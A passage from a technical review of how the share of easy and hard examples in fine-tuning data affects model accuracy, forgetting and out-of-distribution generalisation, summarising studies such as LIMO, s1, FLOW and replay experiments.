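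A few examples from the target data can also show which behaviour the model should learn. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to choose the better of two responses, then tested them on different kinds of data. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on easy pattern puzzles chose correctly on 75% of much harder ones, compared with 50% for guessing. But models also learned shortcuts that worked on the training data and failed on the test data.

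In one experiment, researchers replaced some of the 650 training examples with examples from the test distribution. For most of the distribution shifts they tried, replacing six examples (about 1%) completely changed how the model generalised. One of these shifts tested whether the model preferred responses that echo the user's opinions.

Six examples were not always enough. In one training set, the better response was always the shorter one, while in the test it was always the longer one. The model went on preferring short responses even when 10% of its training examples contradicted this. It fitted the training data almost perfectly, so it may have memorised the exceptions instead of giving up the shortcut. (One sentence in the paper lists this shift among the sensitive ones, but the detailed account treats it as the exception.)

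The mixing experiment by Clymer and colleagues used reward models, and the shifts they name in it are not differences in difficulty, so the 1% figure doesn't show how many hard problems a maths model needs. But the same ambiguity can arise with easy problems. If every school exercise can be solved by plugging its numbers into a familiar formula, a model can learn to do only that. More exercises of the same kind won't correct this, but a competition problem where the formula fails will. This is a reason to keep some hard examples in the mixture even when easy ones are far more plentiful, and to vary them enough that the model can't just memorise them. In the multiplication experiments with small networks, a 1% share of long examples was also enough, but only for the lengths included.

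### Varying the share of hard examples

*SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* varied the share of easy examples in the fine-tuning data for a translation model that had to use the terms prescribed by a glossary. An example counted as easy if the model already chose every prescribed term without seeing the glossary. The model can get such an example right whether it follows the glossary or ignores it, so the example doesn't teach it to use the glossary.

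Every run used 76,000 terminology examples. Raising the share of hard examples from 25% to 50% made no detectable difference, and the 50% set still scored 3.5 points below the set with only hard examples. The gain from hard examples was largest for translation into Russian, at 15.7 points. The terminology data contained no Russian, so the model must have learned to consult the glossary rather than just learning the terms in it. For translation into German, a set with 75% hard examples did slightly better than one with only hard examples.

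In a smaller experiment on a reasoning task, *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared fine-tuning on easy problems with fine-tuning on a mixture of difficulties. In each generated problem, the model had to apply a series of filters and other operations to a range of integers and give a single number as the answer. The base model, Qwen3-4B, attempted each training problem 192 times, and fine-tuning used only its correct solutions. One training set had 100 easy problems. The other had 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard problems, with hard problems defined as those the model had solved at most once in eight attempts.

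On a test with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard problems, the model trained on the mixture scored 69.6% and the one trained only on easy problems scored 65.9%, which was no improvement on the 67.3% before fine-tuning. The 3.7-point difference between the two trained models is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 7.0, and evaluating the same model on another machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points. None of the models fine-tuned this way clearly improved on the hard problems, where they scored between 23.3% and 29.7%, compared with 29.0% before fine-tuning. No training set contained only hard problems, so the experiment measures the effect of adding harder problems to easy ones and can't establish whether the easy ones helped.

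The fine-tuning data was also much easier than the problem set it came from. Hard problems made up 34% of the set, but the model rarely solved them, so they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct solutions used for fine-tuning, or 7.5%. A developer who filters a model's own solutions this way has to count solutions rather than problems to know the mixing fraction.

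## How data size and model strength change the best difficulty

The best difficulty for fine-tuning data depends on how many examples there are and on how capable the model already is. Liu and colleagues studied this because earlier advice conflicted: some researchers recommended discarding easy examples, and others recommended staying close to what the model can already do. They split three datasets into thirds by the length of the reference chain of thought and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in maths, on each third. The best third was not the same for every dataset:

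| Dataset | Test | Easy third | Medium third | Hard third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math, 94,000 examples | MATH | 61.1% | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| OpenMath, 200,000 examples | MATH | 71.7% | 70.1% | 69.0% |
| OpenScience, 200,000 examples | MMLU | 53.4% | 53.0% | 41.2% |

"Easy" here is relative to each dataset, so the easy third of one may have solutions as long as the middle third of another. To isolate the effect of size, Liu and colleagues took training sets of different sizes from OpenR1-Math and removed the 10% of examples with either the longest or the shortest solutions. In small sets, removing the longest solutions raised accuracy, while removing the shortest did little. In large sets, removing the longest lowered accuracy and removing the shortest raised it. These gains came with less training data, which suggests that the removed examples had been lowering accuracy.

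They then trained on OpenMath examples split into seven ranges of solution length, from under 1,000 tokens to between 16,000 and 20,000. For each range they used eight training set sizes, from 1,000 to 128,000 examples. At any fixed size, the average gain on three maths tests rose with difficulty up to a peak and then fell. With more data, the peak moved towards longer solutions. Easy data stopped raising accuracy at smaller training set sizes than harder data did.

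The pattern was similar for a Llama model, for science questions and for other measures of difficulty. When difficulty was measured by how often a 72-billion-parameter maths model solved each problem, the best problems for small training sets were those it solved more than 75% of the time. For larger sets, the best were those it solved 50% to 75% of the time.

This experiment compares equal numbers of examples, but solutions in the hardest range are at least 16 times as long as those in the easiest, so hard examples take much more computing time. A developer with limited computing time could train on many more easy examples than hard ones. Each run also made only one pass through its data, with 64 examples per update, so 1,000 examples gave about 16 updates and 128,000 gave 2,000. Training on small sets of hard examples may have worked badly partly because it involved so few updates, although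 Liu and colleagues report that the training loss had converged.

### The generalisation gap and the extrapolation gap

Liu and colleagues investigated why the best difficulty changes. They used iGSM, a program that generates arithmetic word problems with a chosen number of operations. They first trained a model on problems with 2 to 8 operations, then fine-tuned copies of it, each on problems of a single difficulty. The test had 50 problems at every level from 2 to 20 operations.

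Fine-tuning on easy problems improved accuracy on easy test problems but reduced it on harder ones. Fine-tuning on very hard problems with too little data reduced accuracy at every difficulty level, including on simple problems the model could solve before. With more data, hard training problems began to improve accuracy on hard test problems, while additional easy ones helped little.

Liu and colleagues explain this with two gaps. The *generalisation gap* is the difference between a model's loss on its training examples and its loss on new examples of the same kind. The *extrapolation gap* is the further difference between that kind of example and the test. Leaving out small terms, their bound is

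test loss ≤ training loss + C × √(KL/(2n)) + C × TV

Here n is the number of training examples and C is the largest possible loss on one example. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far fine-tuning moves the model from its starting point. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. The generalisation gap is therefore of order √(KL/n) and shrinks as the dataset grows, but more data of the same kind does not change the extrapolation gap.

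As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that easy data have a KL of 1 and an extrapolation gap of 0.30, while hard data have a KL of 16 and an extrapolation gap of 0.05. Adding √(KL/n) to the extrapolation gap gives:

| Training examples | Easy data | Hard data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 | 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45 |
| 144 | 0.08 + 0.30 = 0.38 | 0.33 + 0.05 = 0.38 |
| 400 | 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 |
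| 10,000 | 0.01 + 0.30 = 0.31 | 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09 |

Fine-tuning on easy data works better than fine-tuning on hard data up to 144 examples, and hard data work better beyond that. Performance with easy data levels off near 0.30, however many examples the developer adds.

The bound doesn't prove that harder data have a larger KL. Liu and colleagues call this claim interpretive, reasoning that fitting harder solutions plausibly requires a larger change to the model. TV is also a crude measure of a difference in difficulty. If the training set contains none of the kinds of problems in the test, TV is 1 whether the training problems are slightly or far easier, although transfer between difficulty levels fades gradually in practice.

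A further experiment, with *dynamic fine-tuning*, fits this account. This method gives more weight to tokens that already have a high probability under the model, so it trains the model less strongly on surprising solutions. It did better than ordinary fine-tuning when the dataset was too small for its difficulty, but ordinary fine-tuning did better once there were enough examples.

### Earlier theory and image experiments

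Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) had already found in *Beyond neural scaling laws* that the best difficulty depends on the amount of data. They analysed a perceptron, a simple classifier that divides inputs into two classes with a straight boundary. A "teacher" perceptron labels random inputs, and a "student" learns the teacher's boundary from some of them. The closer an example is to the boundary, the harder it is.

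Keeping the easiest examples works better than keeping the hardest when there are few examples for each of the student's parameters, and worse when there are many. Easy examples show roughly where the boundary lies, and hard ones locate it precisely, but a student trained on only a few hard examples overfits them. The theory matched simulations with 200 parameters. Sorscher and colleagues found the same reversal when they trained an image network, ResNet18, on subsets of CIFAR-10.

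Pretraining made it possible to discard much more data without losing accuracy. A vision transformer pretrained on a large image collection did as well or better when fine-tuned on only 10% of CIFAR-10 as when fine-tuned on all 50,000 images. Networks trained from scratch on ImageNet could lose only about 20% of their training data before accuracy fell.

The theory also requires an accurate measure of difficulty. If the boundary used to rank the examples is 10 degrees away from the true one, keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset brings no further benefit. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%.

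*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) derives the best selection of examples for a similar linear classifier, given a perfect difficulty ranking. When there are far fewer examples than input dimensions, the best selection keeps the easiest 54%. When there are far more, it keeps only about two hard examples per dimension and leaves out those almost exactly on the decision boundary.

Selecting easy examples when data is scarce reduces error by a much smaller proportion than selecting hard examples when data is plentiful. With one example for every 100 dimensions, Dohmatob's formulas give an error of about 47.1% for training on the easiest 54% of examples and 47.5% for training on the full dataset. With 1,000 examples per dimension, the error is about 0.02% for the best hard examples and 0.76% for the full dataset. Part of the gain from hard examples comes from the squared loss used in training,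 which penalises a classifier for being very confident about easy examples even when it is right.

In an ImageNet experiment in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025), the best difficulty also changed with data size. Keeping easy images worked better when the initial dataset had 160,000 images, and keeping hard ones worked better when it had 1.2 million. But a network trained on the initial dataset also supplied the labels for the next round of training, so the smaller dataset produced less accurate labels. Easy images may have helped because more of their labels were correct.

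### Stronger models can use harder data

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the 7-billion-parameter model benefited from a wider range of difficulties than the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The arithmetic problems allowed a cleaner comparison between two versions of the same model. The best difficulty for fine-tuning was higher for the version initially trained on problems with up to 8 operations than for the version trained on up to 6.

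A stronger model already has more of the required skills, so it may have to change less to fit hard solutions. If the KL for hard data in the invented example fell from 16 to 4, hard data would become the better choice above 16 examples instead of 144.

The difficulty of the solution matters as well as that of the problem. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned models on two kinds of solution to the 7,500 training problems in MATH. Long solutions came from a model that explores several approaches and checks its work, and short ones came from a model that writes more direct solutions. These are the average scores of the Qwen2.5 models on five maths tests:

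| Parameters | Short solutions | Long solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.5% | 14.8% |
| 1.5 billion | 34.2% | 27.0% |
| 3 billion | 43.4% | 40.3% |
| 7 billion | 47.2% | 48.9% |
| 14 billion | 54.3% | 59.2% |
| 32 billion | 59.3% | 73.0% |

Long solutions hurt a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in maths much less than a general model of the same size, so size was not the only factor.

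Small models may also need more long solutions than this experiment supplied. In *Through the Valley* (2025), training on 8,000 long solutions reduced the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to about a quarter of its original level. All the models in the study recovered when trained on more examples, and the larger ones recovered faster and more fully.

Li and colleagues also tested mixtures of long and short solutions. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 45.9% when trained on 20% long solutions and 80% short ones, higher than with either kind alone. A similar Llama model scored 35.1% with the mixture, compared with 33.1% for short solutions and 32.5% for long ones. Mixing solutions from a large and a small teacher model, with 20% from the large one, also did better than using either teacher alone.

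The Qwen mixture's advantage over short solutions is uncertain. Three more correct answers on a 40-problem test account for 1.5 points of the 2.5-point gain. The 20% share was also the best of several that the researchers compared on the same five tests. The model's answers averaged 576 tokens after training on short solutions, 3,385 after long ones and 1,249 after the mixture. The mixture may have taught the model to consider alternatives without getting stuck in repeated reasoning.

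*Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites related work in which small models usually learned best from a teacher set to reason partway between two styles. These experiments changed the solutions but kept the problems the same. The results therefore support giving a small model simpler explanations of hard problems, but they don't test whether easier problems would help.

### The case for discarding easy problems

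Two influential datasets from 2025 were built the opposite way, by removing problems that models could already solve. For *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with tens of millions of maths problems. They discarded those that a 7-billion-parameter maths model solved within a few attempts, then those that much stronger models solved too often. They selected 817 of the remaining problems, with carefully chosen solutions.

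After fine-tuning on these, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 57.1% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult school competition, up from 16.5%. The same model solved 50.2% after training on a general collection of 114,000 examples.

Ye and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty on its own with three sets of 500 problems, all with solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The easiest set came from levels 1 and 2 of MATH, the next from levels 3 to 5, and the hardest from past AIME competitions. The hardest set gave the best result on the 2024 AIME, 51.5%, and they attributed a 16% improvement to changing the problems. Past AIME problems also resemble the test in style, so difficulty may not explain the whole gain. But the hardest set also gave the best result on MATH, 91.2%, even though the other two sets matched that test more closely.

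The quality of the solutions mattered about as much. When Ye and colleagues kept 500 problems fixed and changed only solution quality, AIME accuracy differed by about 15 percentage points between the best and worst solutions.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, started with 59,029 questions and removed faulty ones, leaving 51,581. They then dropped every question that either of two Qwen models answered correctly, leaving 24,496. They chose 1,000 training questions across many subjects, favouring those with long solutions. The final set wasn't purely hard, because 384 of its questions came from trusted sources and skipped the difficulty filter.

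The same 32-billion-parameter model as in LIMO solved 50.0% of the AIME problems after training on this set, and 36.7% after training on 1,000 random questions. A Qwen model could answer more than half of the questions in the larger pool, so the random set was probably a roughly even mixture of easy and hard. This is the closest either study comes to a test of mixing. However, the selected questions were also more varied and had longer solutions, and the AIME difference is only four problems out of 30. Training on all 59,000 questions gave 53.3%, which was not clearly different from the result with the 1,000 selected questions, but took 394 hours of GPU time instead of 7.

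Data size alone can't explain why these results differ from those of Liu and colleagues. LIMO and s1 used about 1,000 examples, which was the smallest size in the OpenMath experiment, and easier data worked best at that size. Model strength is a more plausible explanation, since both used a 32-billion-parameter model with extensive mathematical pretraining. Li and colleagues found that a model of this size gained much more from long solutions than from short ones, even with only 7,500 problems. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned an older Qwen model of the same size on the LIMO data, it solved only 10.0% of the AIME problems. They didn't train the older model on easier data, so we can't tell from this experiment whether that would have worked better.

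Dohmatob and colleagues instead propose that hard examples help when the model that writes the solutions is already good at the task. They treat the 32-billion-parameter base model as the one that writes the solutions and consider it strong on most AIME problems. But this model solved only 16.5% of AIME problems before fine-tuning, and stronger models wrote many of the solutions in LIMO and all of those in s1.

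The paper also collects results suggesting that small training sets are not enough for the hardest AIME questions. Accuracy on these questions was 28.4% with 1,000 training examples, 52.1% with 10,000 and 64.9% with a million, although the examples came from different datasets. A strong model may therefore need only a few hard examples to use skills it already has, but many more to learn new ones.

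### From separate difficulty levels to mixtures

Liu and colleagues trained on each difficulty range separately, so their results don't show how two ranges would perform together. The range that works best alone may not be the most useful addition to a mixture, because it may teach much the same things as the data already there. Removing the easiest or hardest tenth of a dataset comes closer to testing mixtures, but it tests only small changes at the extremes.

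In the invented example, easy and hard data tie at 0.38 with 144 examples. If an even mixture's extrapolation gap is the average of the easy and hard gaps, 0.175, the mixture does better than both only if its KL is below 6.25. That is less than 8.5, the average of the KLs for easy data (1) and hard data (16). If the mixture's KL is as high as hard data's, its total is 0.51, which is worse than either. The experiments on separate ranges give no estimate of the KL for a mixture.

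The best mixture also depends on how hard the test is. If half the test problems are easy and half are hard, an even mixture matches the test exactly, while training only on easy or only on hard problems gives a TV of 0.5. Liu and colleagues' tests covered a wide range of difficulty, which would favour such a mixture. On a purely hard test, TV can be as large as the fraction of easy examples in the training data, so 30% easy examples could add up to 0.3 × C to the bound.

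## Easy examples, forgetting and accuracy outside the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning on one task often makes a language model worse at others, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), supervised fine-tuning lowered general-ability scores by an average of 33.2 percentage points. Forgetting can matter even to a developer who cares about only one task. In one case, fine-tuning raised the share of correct maths answers from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following formatting instructions, and its score for following difficult instructions fell from 50.1% to 21.3%.

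Several researchers argue that easy examples reduce this damage and improve out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy more generally. OOD accuracy can be measured with quite different kinds of test, and easy examples can help on one kind but not another. After fine-tuning a model on school maths, a developer might test it on a different task, such as programming, or on harder versions of the same task, such as competition problems. A third kind of test keeps the task but changes the material, for example by asking a model trained on photographs to recognise drawings.

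### Why easy examples might cause less forgetting

For a single token, the training signal is proportional to 1 minus the probability the model gives the correct token. This difference is 0.1 when the probability is 0.9, and 0.99 when it is 0.01. Training on answers the model already gives high probability therefore changes the weights very little. Unlikely answers cause much larger changes to these weights, which the model's other abilities also depend on.

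Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turn this into a bound in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*. If η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and L is the average loss on the current batch, then in one step

increase in loss on old tasks ≤ C₁ × η × √L + C₂ × η² × L

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. When η is small, the first term dominates. A token with probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, so the bound is about 6.6 times as high for the second. This is only an upper limit. A large update does no harm if it happens not to affect what the old tasks need.

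In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) instead measured the total distance between the original and fine-tuned models, using KL divergence on the new task, and compared it with the drop in performance on earlier tasks. A curve based on this distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting for a small image network and 71% for language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a looser relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets. Distance from the original model seems to help predict forgetting but not fully explain it.

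In this argument, an example is "easy" if the model has a low loss on the given answer. A simple problem with an oddly written solution can have a high loss. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simplified linear model that even correct training answers cause forgetting if the model also has to fit their style. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025), training on answers written by a language model damaged other abilities much less than training on the datasets' original answers. Training on the original answers but skipping the tokens with the highest loss gave a comparable benefit. A developer might therefore reduce forgetting by rewriting the solutions to hard problems, without adding any easy ones.

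### Giving easy examples more weight

Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025) tested the idea directly in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*. Their method, FLOW, keeps the whole dataset but multiplies each example's loss by a fixed weight:

weight = exp(−initial loss / τ)

The initial loss is the pretrained model's loss on the example before fine-tuning, and τ is the median of these losses. An example with a loss at the median gets a weight of 0.37, one at half the median gets 0.61, and one at three times the median gets 0.05. If half of the examples had a loss of 0.5 and the other half a loss of 1.5, the easy half would receive 73% of the total weight.

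Putting all the weight on the easiest example would keep the model closest to its starting point but teach it almost nothing. Sanyal and colleagues therefore add a penalty, scaled by τ, for concentrating the weight on a few examples. The exponential formula gives the weights that exactly minimise the sum of this penalty and the weighted average of the initial losses.

They also analyse a linear model. Let e be the difference between the pretrained coefficients and the correct coefficients for the new task. Before fine-tuning, the squared error on an input x is (e·x)², so an example is easy if its input barely varies in the direction of e. Such an example says little about how far to move in that direction, and giving it more weight slows the movement. In the simplest case, with uncorrelated inputs and the learning rates in the analysis, ordinary fine-tuning removes the whole difference in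 one step. With FLOW, the fraction remaining after K steps is

(2|e|² / (τ + 2|e|²))^K

If τ is the median initial loss, about 81% of the difference remains after one step and 13% after ten. The model would still reach the new task's solution eventually, so in this analysis the weights delay forgetting, and the result depends on when training stops.

In the main language experiment, Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on 395,000 maths examples. They measured the target with GSM8K, the school maths word problems, and used three other tests for earlier abilities:

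| Gemma 2 2B | Common sense | General knowledge (MMLU) | Programming (MBPP) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 57.2% | 49.6% | 28.4% | 24.5% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 55.1% | 45.6% | 16.8% | 63.4% |
| FLOW | 57.6% | 49.3% | 26.8% | 62.6% |

Averaged over the three earlier abilities, the model trained with FLOW scored 5.4 points higher than the one trained with standard fine-tuning, with most of the difference coming from programming. On GSM8K, the target task, it scored 0.8 points lower. For Llama 3.2 3B, FLOW scored 9.5 points higher on the earlier abilities and 1.4 points lower on GSM8K. The loss on the target task was larger in image classification. Standard fine-tuning of a ResNet-50 network on six new datasets cut its accuracy on ImageNet, its original task, from 79.0% to 36.9%, while FLOW kept it at 76.1%. But average accuracy on the new datasets was 86.3% with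 FLOW and 91.8% with standard fine-tuning.

The target result was worse each time with FLOW, so it is not a case of positive distribution shift, and a developer who judges a model only on the target would have no reason to use it. Penalising changes to the weights is a simpler method and came close to FLOW. For Gemma, it gave 62.9% on GSM8K, slightly better than FLOW, and kept programming at 24.8%.

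Prashant and colleagues found a setting where FLOW works badly. They taught two models facts about 200 fictional authors, then tested them on those facts and on four general benchmarks:

| Model and method | Accuracy on new facts | Average change on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, standard | 83.5% | −9.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, FLOW | 77.5% | −8.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B, FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 points |
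| Llama-3-8B, standard | 83.3% | −9.0 points |
| Llama-3-8B, FLOW | 76.0% | −12.2 points |
| Llama-3-8B, FINCH | 84.3% | −1.2 points |

The model assigns low probability to the invented names and facts, but they are what it has to learn, so reducing their weight works against the purpose of fine-tuning. FINCH, Prashant and colleagues' own method, leaves every example at full weight and makes the learning rate inversely proportional to the square root of the recent loss, which keeps the main term of their bound constant. Its results suggest that a model can learn from hard examples with little forgetting if training steps are smaller while the loss is high. If so, easy examples aren't necessary for preserving old abilities.

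### Training on images the model gets wrong

In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested accuracy on the same task with different material. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL models, which take images as well as text, to name the object in a photograph. The training pool had 100 photographs from each of 100 ImageNet categories. The model attempted each photograph eight times. A photograph counted as easy if all eight answers were correct, hard if none were, and medium otherwise. The researchers trained on equal numbers of each kind for 100 steps.

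One OOD test, ImageNet-R, contains artistic renditions of objects. The other, ImageNet-A, contains natural photographs that tend to fool image classifiers. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training images | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 57.3% | 41.1% |
| Easy | 79.2% | 59.4% | 42.2% |
| Medium | 85.5% | 58.7% | 42.5% |
| Hard | 85.3% | 43.3% | 34.9% |

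Training on hard images raised accuracy on ordinary photographs by 7.08 points but lowered it on artistic renditions by 14.07 points. Medium images gave the same gain on photographs without the loss on renditions. Easy images did no harm, but the model learned little from them. The pattern was much weaker in a second task, finding the object that a phrase describes. Training the same model on hard examples of that task changed accuracy on the two out-of-distribution tests by +0.4 and −1.0 points.

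Hard images produced larger gradients throughout training, as the mechanism predicts. Lu and colleagues suggest that the resulting updates may fit noisy or ambiguous patterns. The scoring rule could also contribute, because it required answers to match the official label exactly. An image could count as hard because the model used another word for the object, and training on such images would teach it which words the labels use rather than how to recognise objects.

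Even a small share of hard images lowered accuracy. They made up 13.5% of the full training pool. When Lu and colleagues limited them to 5%, accuracy was still 3.7 points lower on ImageNet-R and 2.5 points lower on ImageNet-A than with no hard images.

Lu and colleagues ran these experiments to test an explanation of why RL usually generalises better than SFT. The RL method they studied, GRPO, scores each attempt relative to the other attempts at the same problem. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, there is no difference to learn from, so RL learns almost entirely from medium examples, while SFT also learns from the hard ones. If this explains the advantage, SFT should match RL once the hard examples are gone. Averaged over four OOD tests from the two tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.6% after SFT on everything, 59.5% after GRPO and 60.4% after SFT on medium examples. SFT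 on easy and medium examples gave 61.1%. (The paper reports 62.1%, but its four scores average 61.1%.)

Most of this improvement came from removing hard examples. Adding easy examples to the medium ones contributed only 0.7 points, and 0.4 for the 3-billion-parameter model. For a third model, MiniCPM-V-4, it raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 1.2 points but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.1. The study gives stronger evidence for leaving out images the model always gets wrong than for including ones it always gets right.

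Shenfeld and colleagues offer another explanation for why RL causes less forgetting than SFT. They argue that training on the model's own answers favours solutions close to what the model already does. They tested this with a small network that had to show whether a handwritten digit was odd or even by naming any digit of the same parity. SFT caused more forgetting than RL when the correct labels were chosen arbitrarily, but less than RL when they were the ones closest to the network's existing predictions.

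The two explanations overlap, since an image that the model gets wrong eight times out of eight has a label that the model rarely produces. An experiment by Lu and colleagues helps to separate them by training models on visual reasoning problems and averaging their scores on six benchmarks. SFT on the larger model's own correct solutions gave 53.2%, and GRPO gave 53.1%. SFT on a stronger model's solutions gave 53.9% with all problems and 55.3% with only the medium-difficulty ones. Choosing problems by difficulty therefore helped even when the solutions came from another model. But these benchmarks tested reasoning, so they don't show which approach better preserves unrelated abilities.

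### Hard comparisons in preference data

Very hard examples can also reduce performance on the target itself. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* using preference data. Each example has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

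The researchers measured difficulty by training models on half of the data and calculating their loss on the other half, repeating this with three random splits. A pair is hard if models trained on other pairs still fail to prefer the right response. Different models learned the pairs in much the same order.

They then trained on only the easiest half of a widely used dataset. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's responses with GPT-4 Turbo's, the win rate rose from 12.5% to 28.9% for a Mistral model and from 15.5% to 25.3% for a Llama model. The paper's summary reports these gains as 9 to 16 points. Part of the improvement probably comes from longer responses, which judges tend to favour. After correcting for length, the gains were 12.0 points for the Mistral model and 6.7 for the Llama model.

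The easy pairs worked about as well shuffled as sorted. Changing the learning rate didn't prevent the decline from hard pairs. To check for wrong labels, Gao and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the hardest 40% of pairs, which didn't help either. This rules out that most of those labels were wrong, but not that a large minority were. If 30% of them had been wrong, swapping them all would have left 70% wrong. A more selective correction, which used a separate reward model to find the errors, raised the win rates by less than a point.

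Gao and colleagues conclude that the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. To support this, they trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on pairs sorted from easy to hard. They estimated that performance peaked with the easiest 64% of pairs for the 3-billion-parameter model and the easiest 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one. Stronger models could use harder data, as in the maths experiments by Liu and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter model also did slightly better with its own difficulty ranking than with one from a 3-billion-parameter model. Keeping only the very easiest pairs also gave poor results.

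Forgetting doesn't seem to explain the decline. If the model had been forgetting what it learned from easy pairs as training moved on to hard ones, mixing random pairs into every batch should have helped, but it didn't.

### Replaying general data

Developers can also limit forgetting by mixing general text, such as encyclopedia articles, or conversations into the fine-tuning data, which is called *replay*. Replay gives the model direct practice on earlier material, while easy examples of the new task, such as simple maths problems, can protect unrelated abilities only by keeping the updates small.

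Replay can also improve performance on the target task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models of 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, of which 4 million came from the target task. Standard training put all the target data in a final stage. Replay mixed general web text into that stage and shortened the first stage to keep the total amount of training the same. Without replay, the model would have needed 1.87 times as much target data to reach the same loss on instruction following, 1.49 times as much for maths and 1.09 times as much for code.

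The next experiments fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Adding general instruction data to demonstrations of web navigation raised accuracy by up to 4.5%, from 32.9% without this added data (called replay). It worked better than adding demonstrations from a different web navigation dataset, although those were more similar to the target data. Adding general text to 200 million tokens of Basque raised accuracy on Basque questions by up to 2%. In these experiments the general data was added without removing any target data, so training took longer. If half the data is replay, the number of steps doubles.

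Here the shift helps the target, unlike with FLOW. Kotha and Liang suggest two reasons. Replay slightly reduces an instability in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and it may keep the model from overfitting a small target dataset. The benefit was largest when the target data were rare in pretraining. In the code experiments, replay no longer helped once three quarters of the target data had appeared in the first stage. Someone fine-tuning a model on maths may therefore gain little, because modern models see a lot of maths beforehand.

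The effect on old abilities also depends on the general data. *CapTrack* (2026) compared training on a general instruction dataset with training on legal data, and neither consistently caused less forgetting. The general data protected some abilities in some models and made others worse.

### When harder examples make a model more robust

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned an image network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, which were either the easiest, the hardest or a random selection, and tested it on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of images collected by repeating the original procedure. Robustness was greatest after training on the hardest images and lowest after training on the easiest.

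Their measure, *effective robustness*, is not OOD accuracy itself. Models with higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 almost always have higher accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 as well, so the researchers fitted a curve to many models and measured how far above it a network lies:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − OOD accuracy expected from in-distribution accuracy

According to their curve, a network with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 should get about 79.5% on CIFAR-10.1, and one with 80% should get about 66.4%. A network that gets 80% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on CIFAR-10.1 therefore has an effective robustness of 3.6 points, although its OOD accuracy is far below what an ordinary network with 90% on CIFAR-10 should get. Training only on the hardest images had a similar drawback, as it gave lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 than training on random images. Starting with all the images and gradually removing the easy ones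 didn't combine high accuracy with high robustness either.

The difference in measures can't fully explain why this study's results conflict with those of Lu and colleagues, who found that hard images raised in-distribution accuracy but sharply lowered OOD accuracy. The difference in test sets may explain more. Andreassen and colleagues point to evidence that CIFAR-10.1 contains more hard images than CIFAR-10, and suggest that hard training images may resemble CIFAR-10.1 more. ImageNet-R changes the style of the pictures, so training on hard photographs has no such advantage there. Andreassen and colleagues also suggest that hard images may be more varied.

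Another experiment tested whether preventing forgetting would preserve robustness. Fine-tuning a network on CIFAR-10 cut its accuracy on ImageNet, its original task, from 69% to 39%. Replaying ImageNet images during fine-tuning kept ImageNet accuracy at 63%, but effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 did not improve. So a method that protects earlier abilities does not necessarily help the model with unfamiliar versions of the new task.

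The same caution applies to harder versions. In the arithmetic experiments by Liu and colleagues, hard training problems, unlike easy ones, improved accuracy on hard tests once there were enough of them to shrink the generalisation gap. Both the training problems and the tests were hard because they required more operations. In contrast, training on images that the model always got wrong made it worse at recognising the hard photographs in ImageNet-A. Hard examples may need to share the test's kind of difficulty, and a low pass rate alone doesn't show that they do.

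## Reinforcement learning on mixtures of easy and hard tasks

In reinforcement learning (RL), unlike in supervised fine-tuning, a model has to produce a correct answer before it can learn from one, so a problem's difficulty determines whether the model can learn anything from it.

Most RL studies of easy and hard data use GRPO or a close relative, in which the score of each attempt is called the *advantage*:

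advantage = reward − average reward of the group

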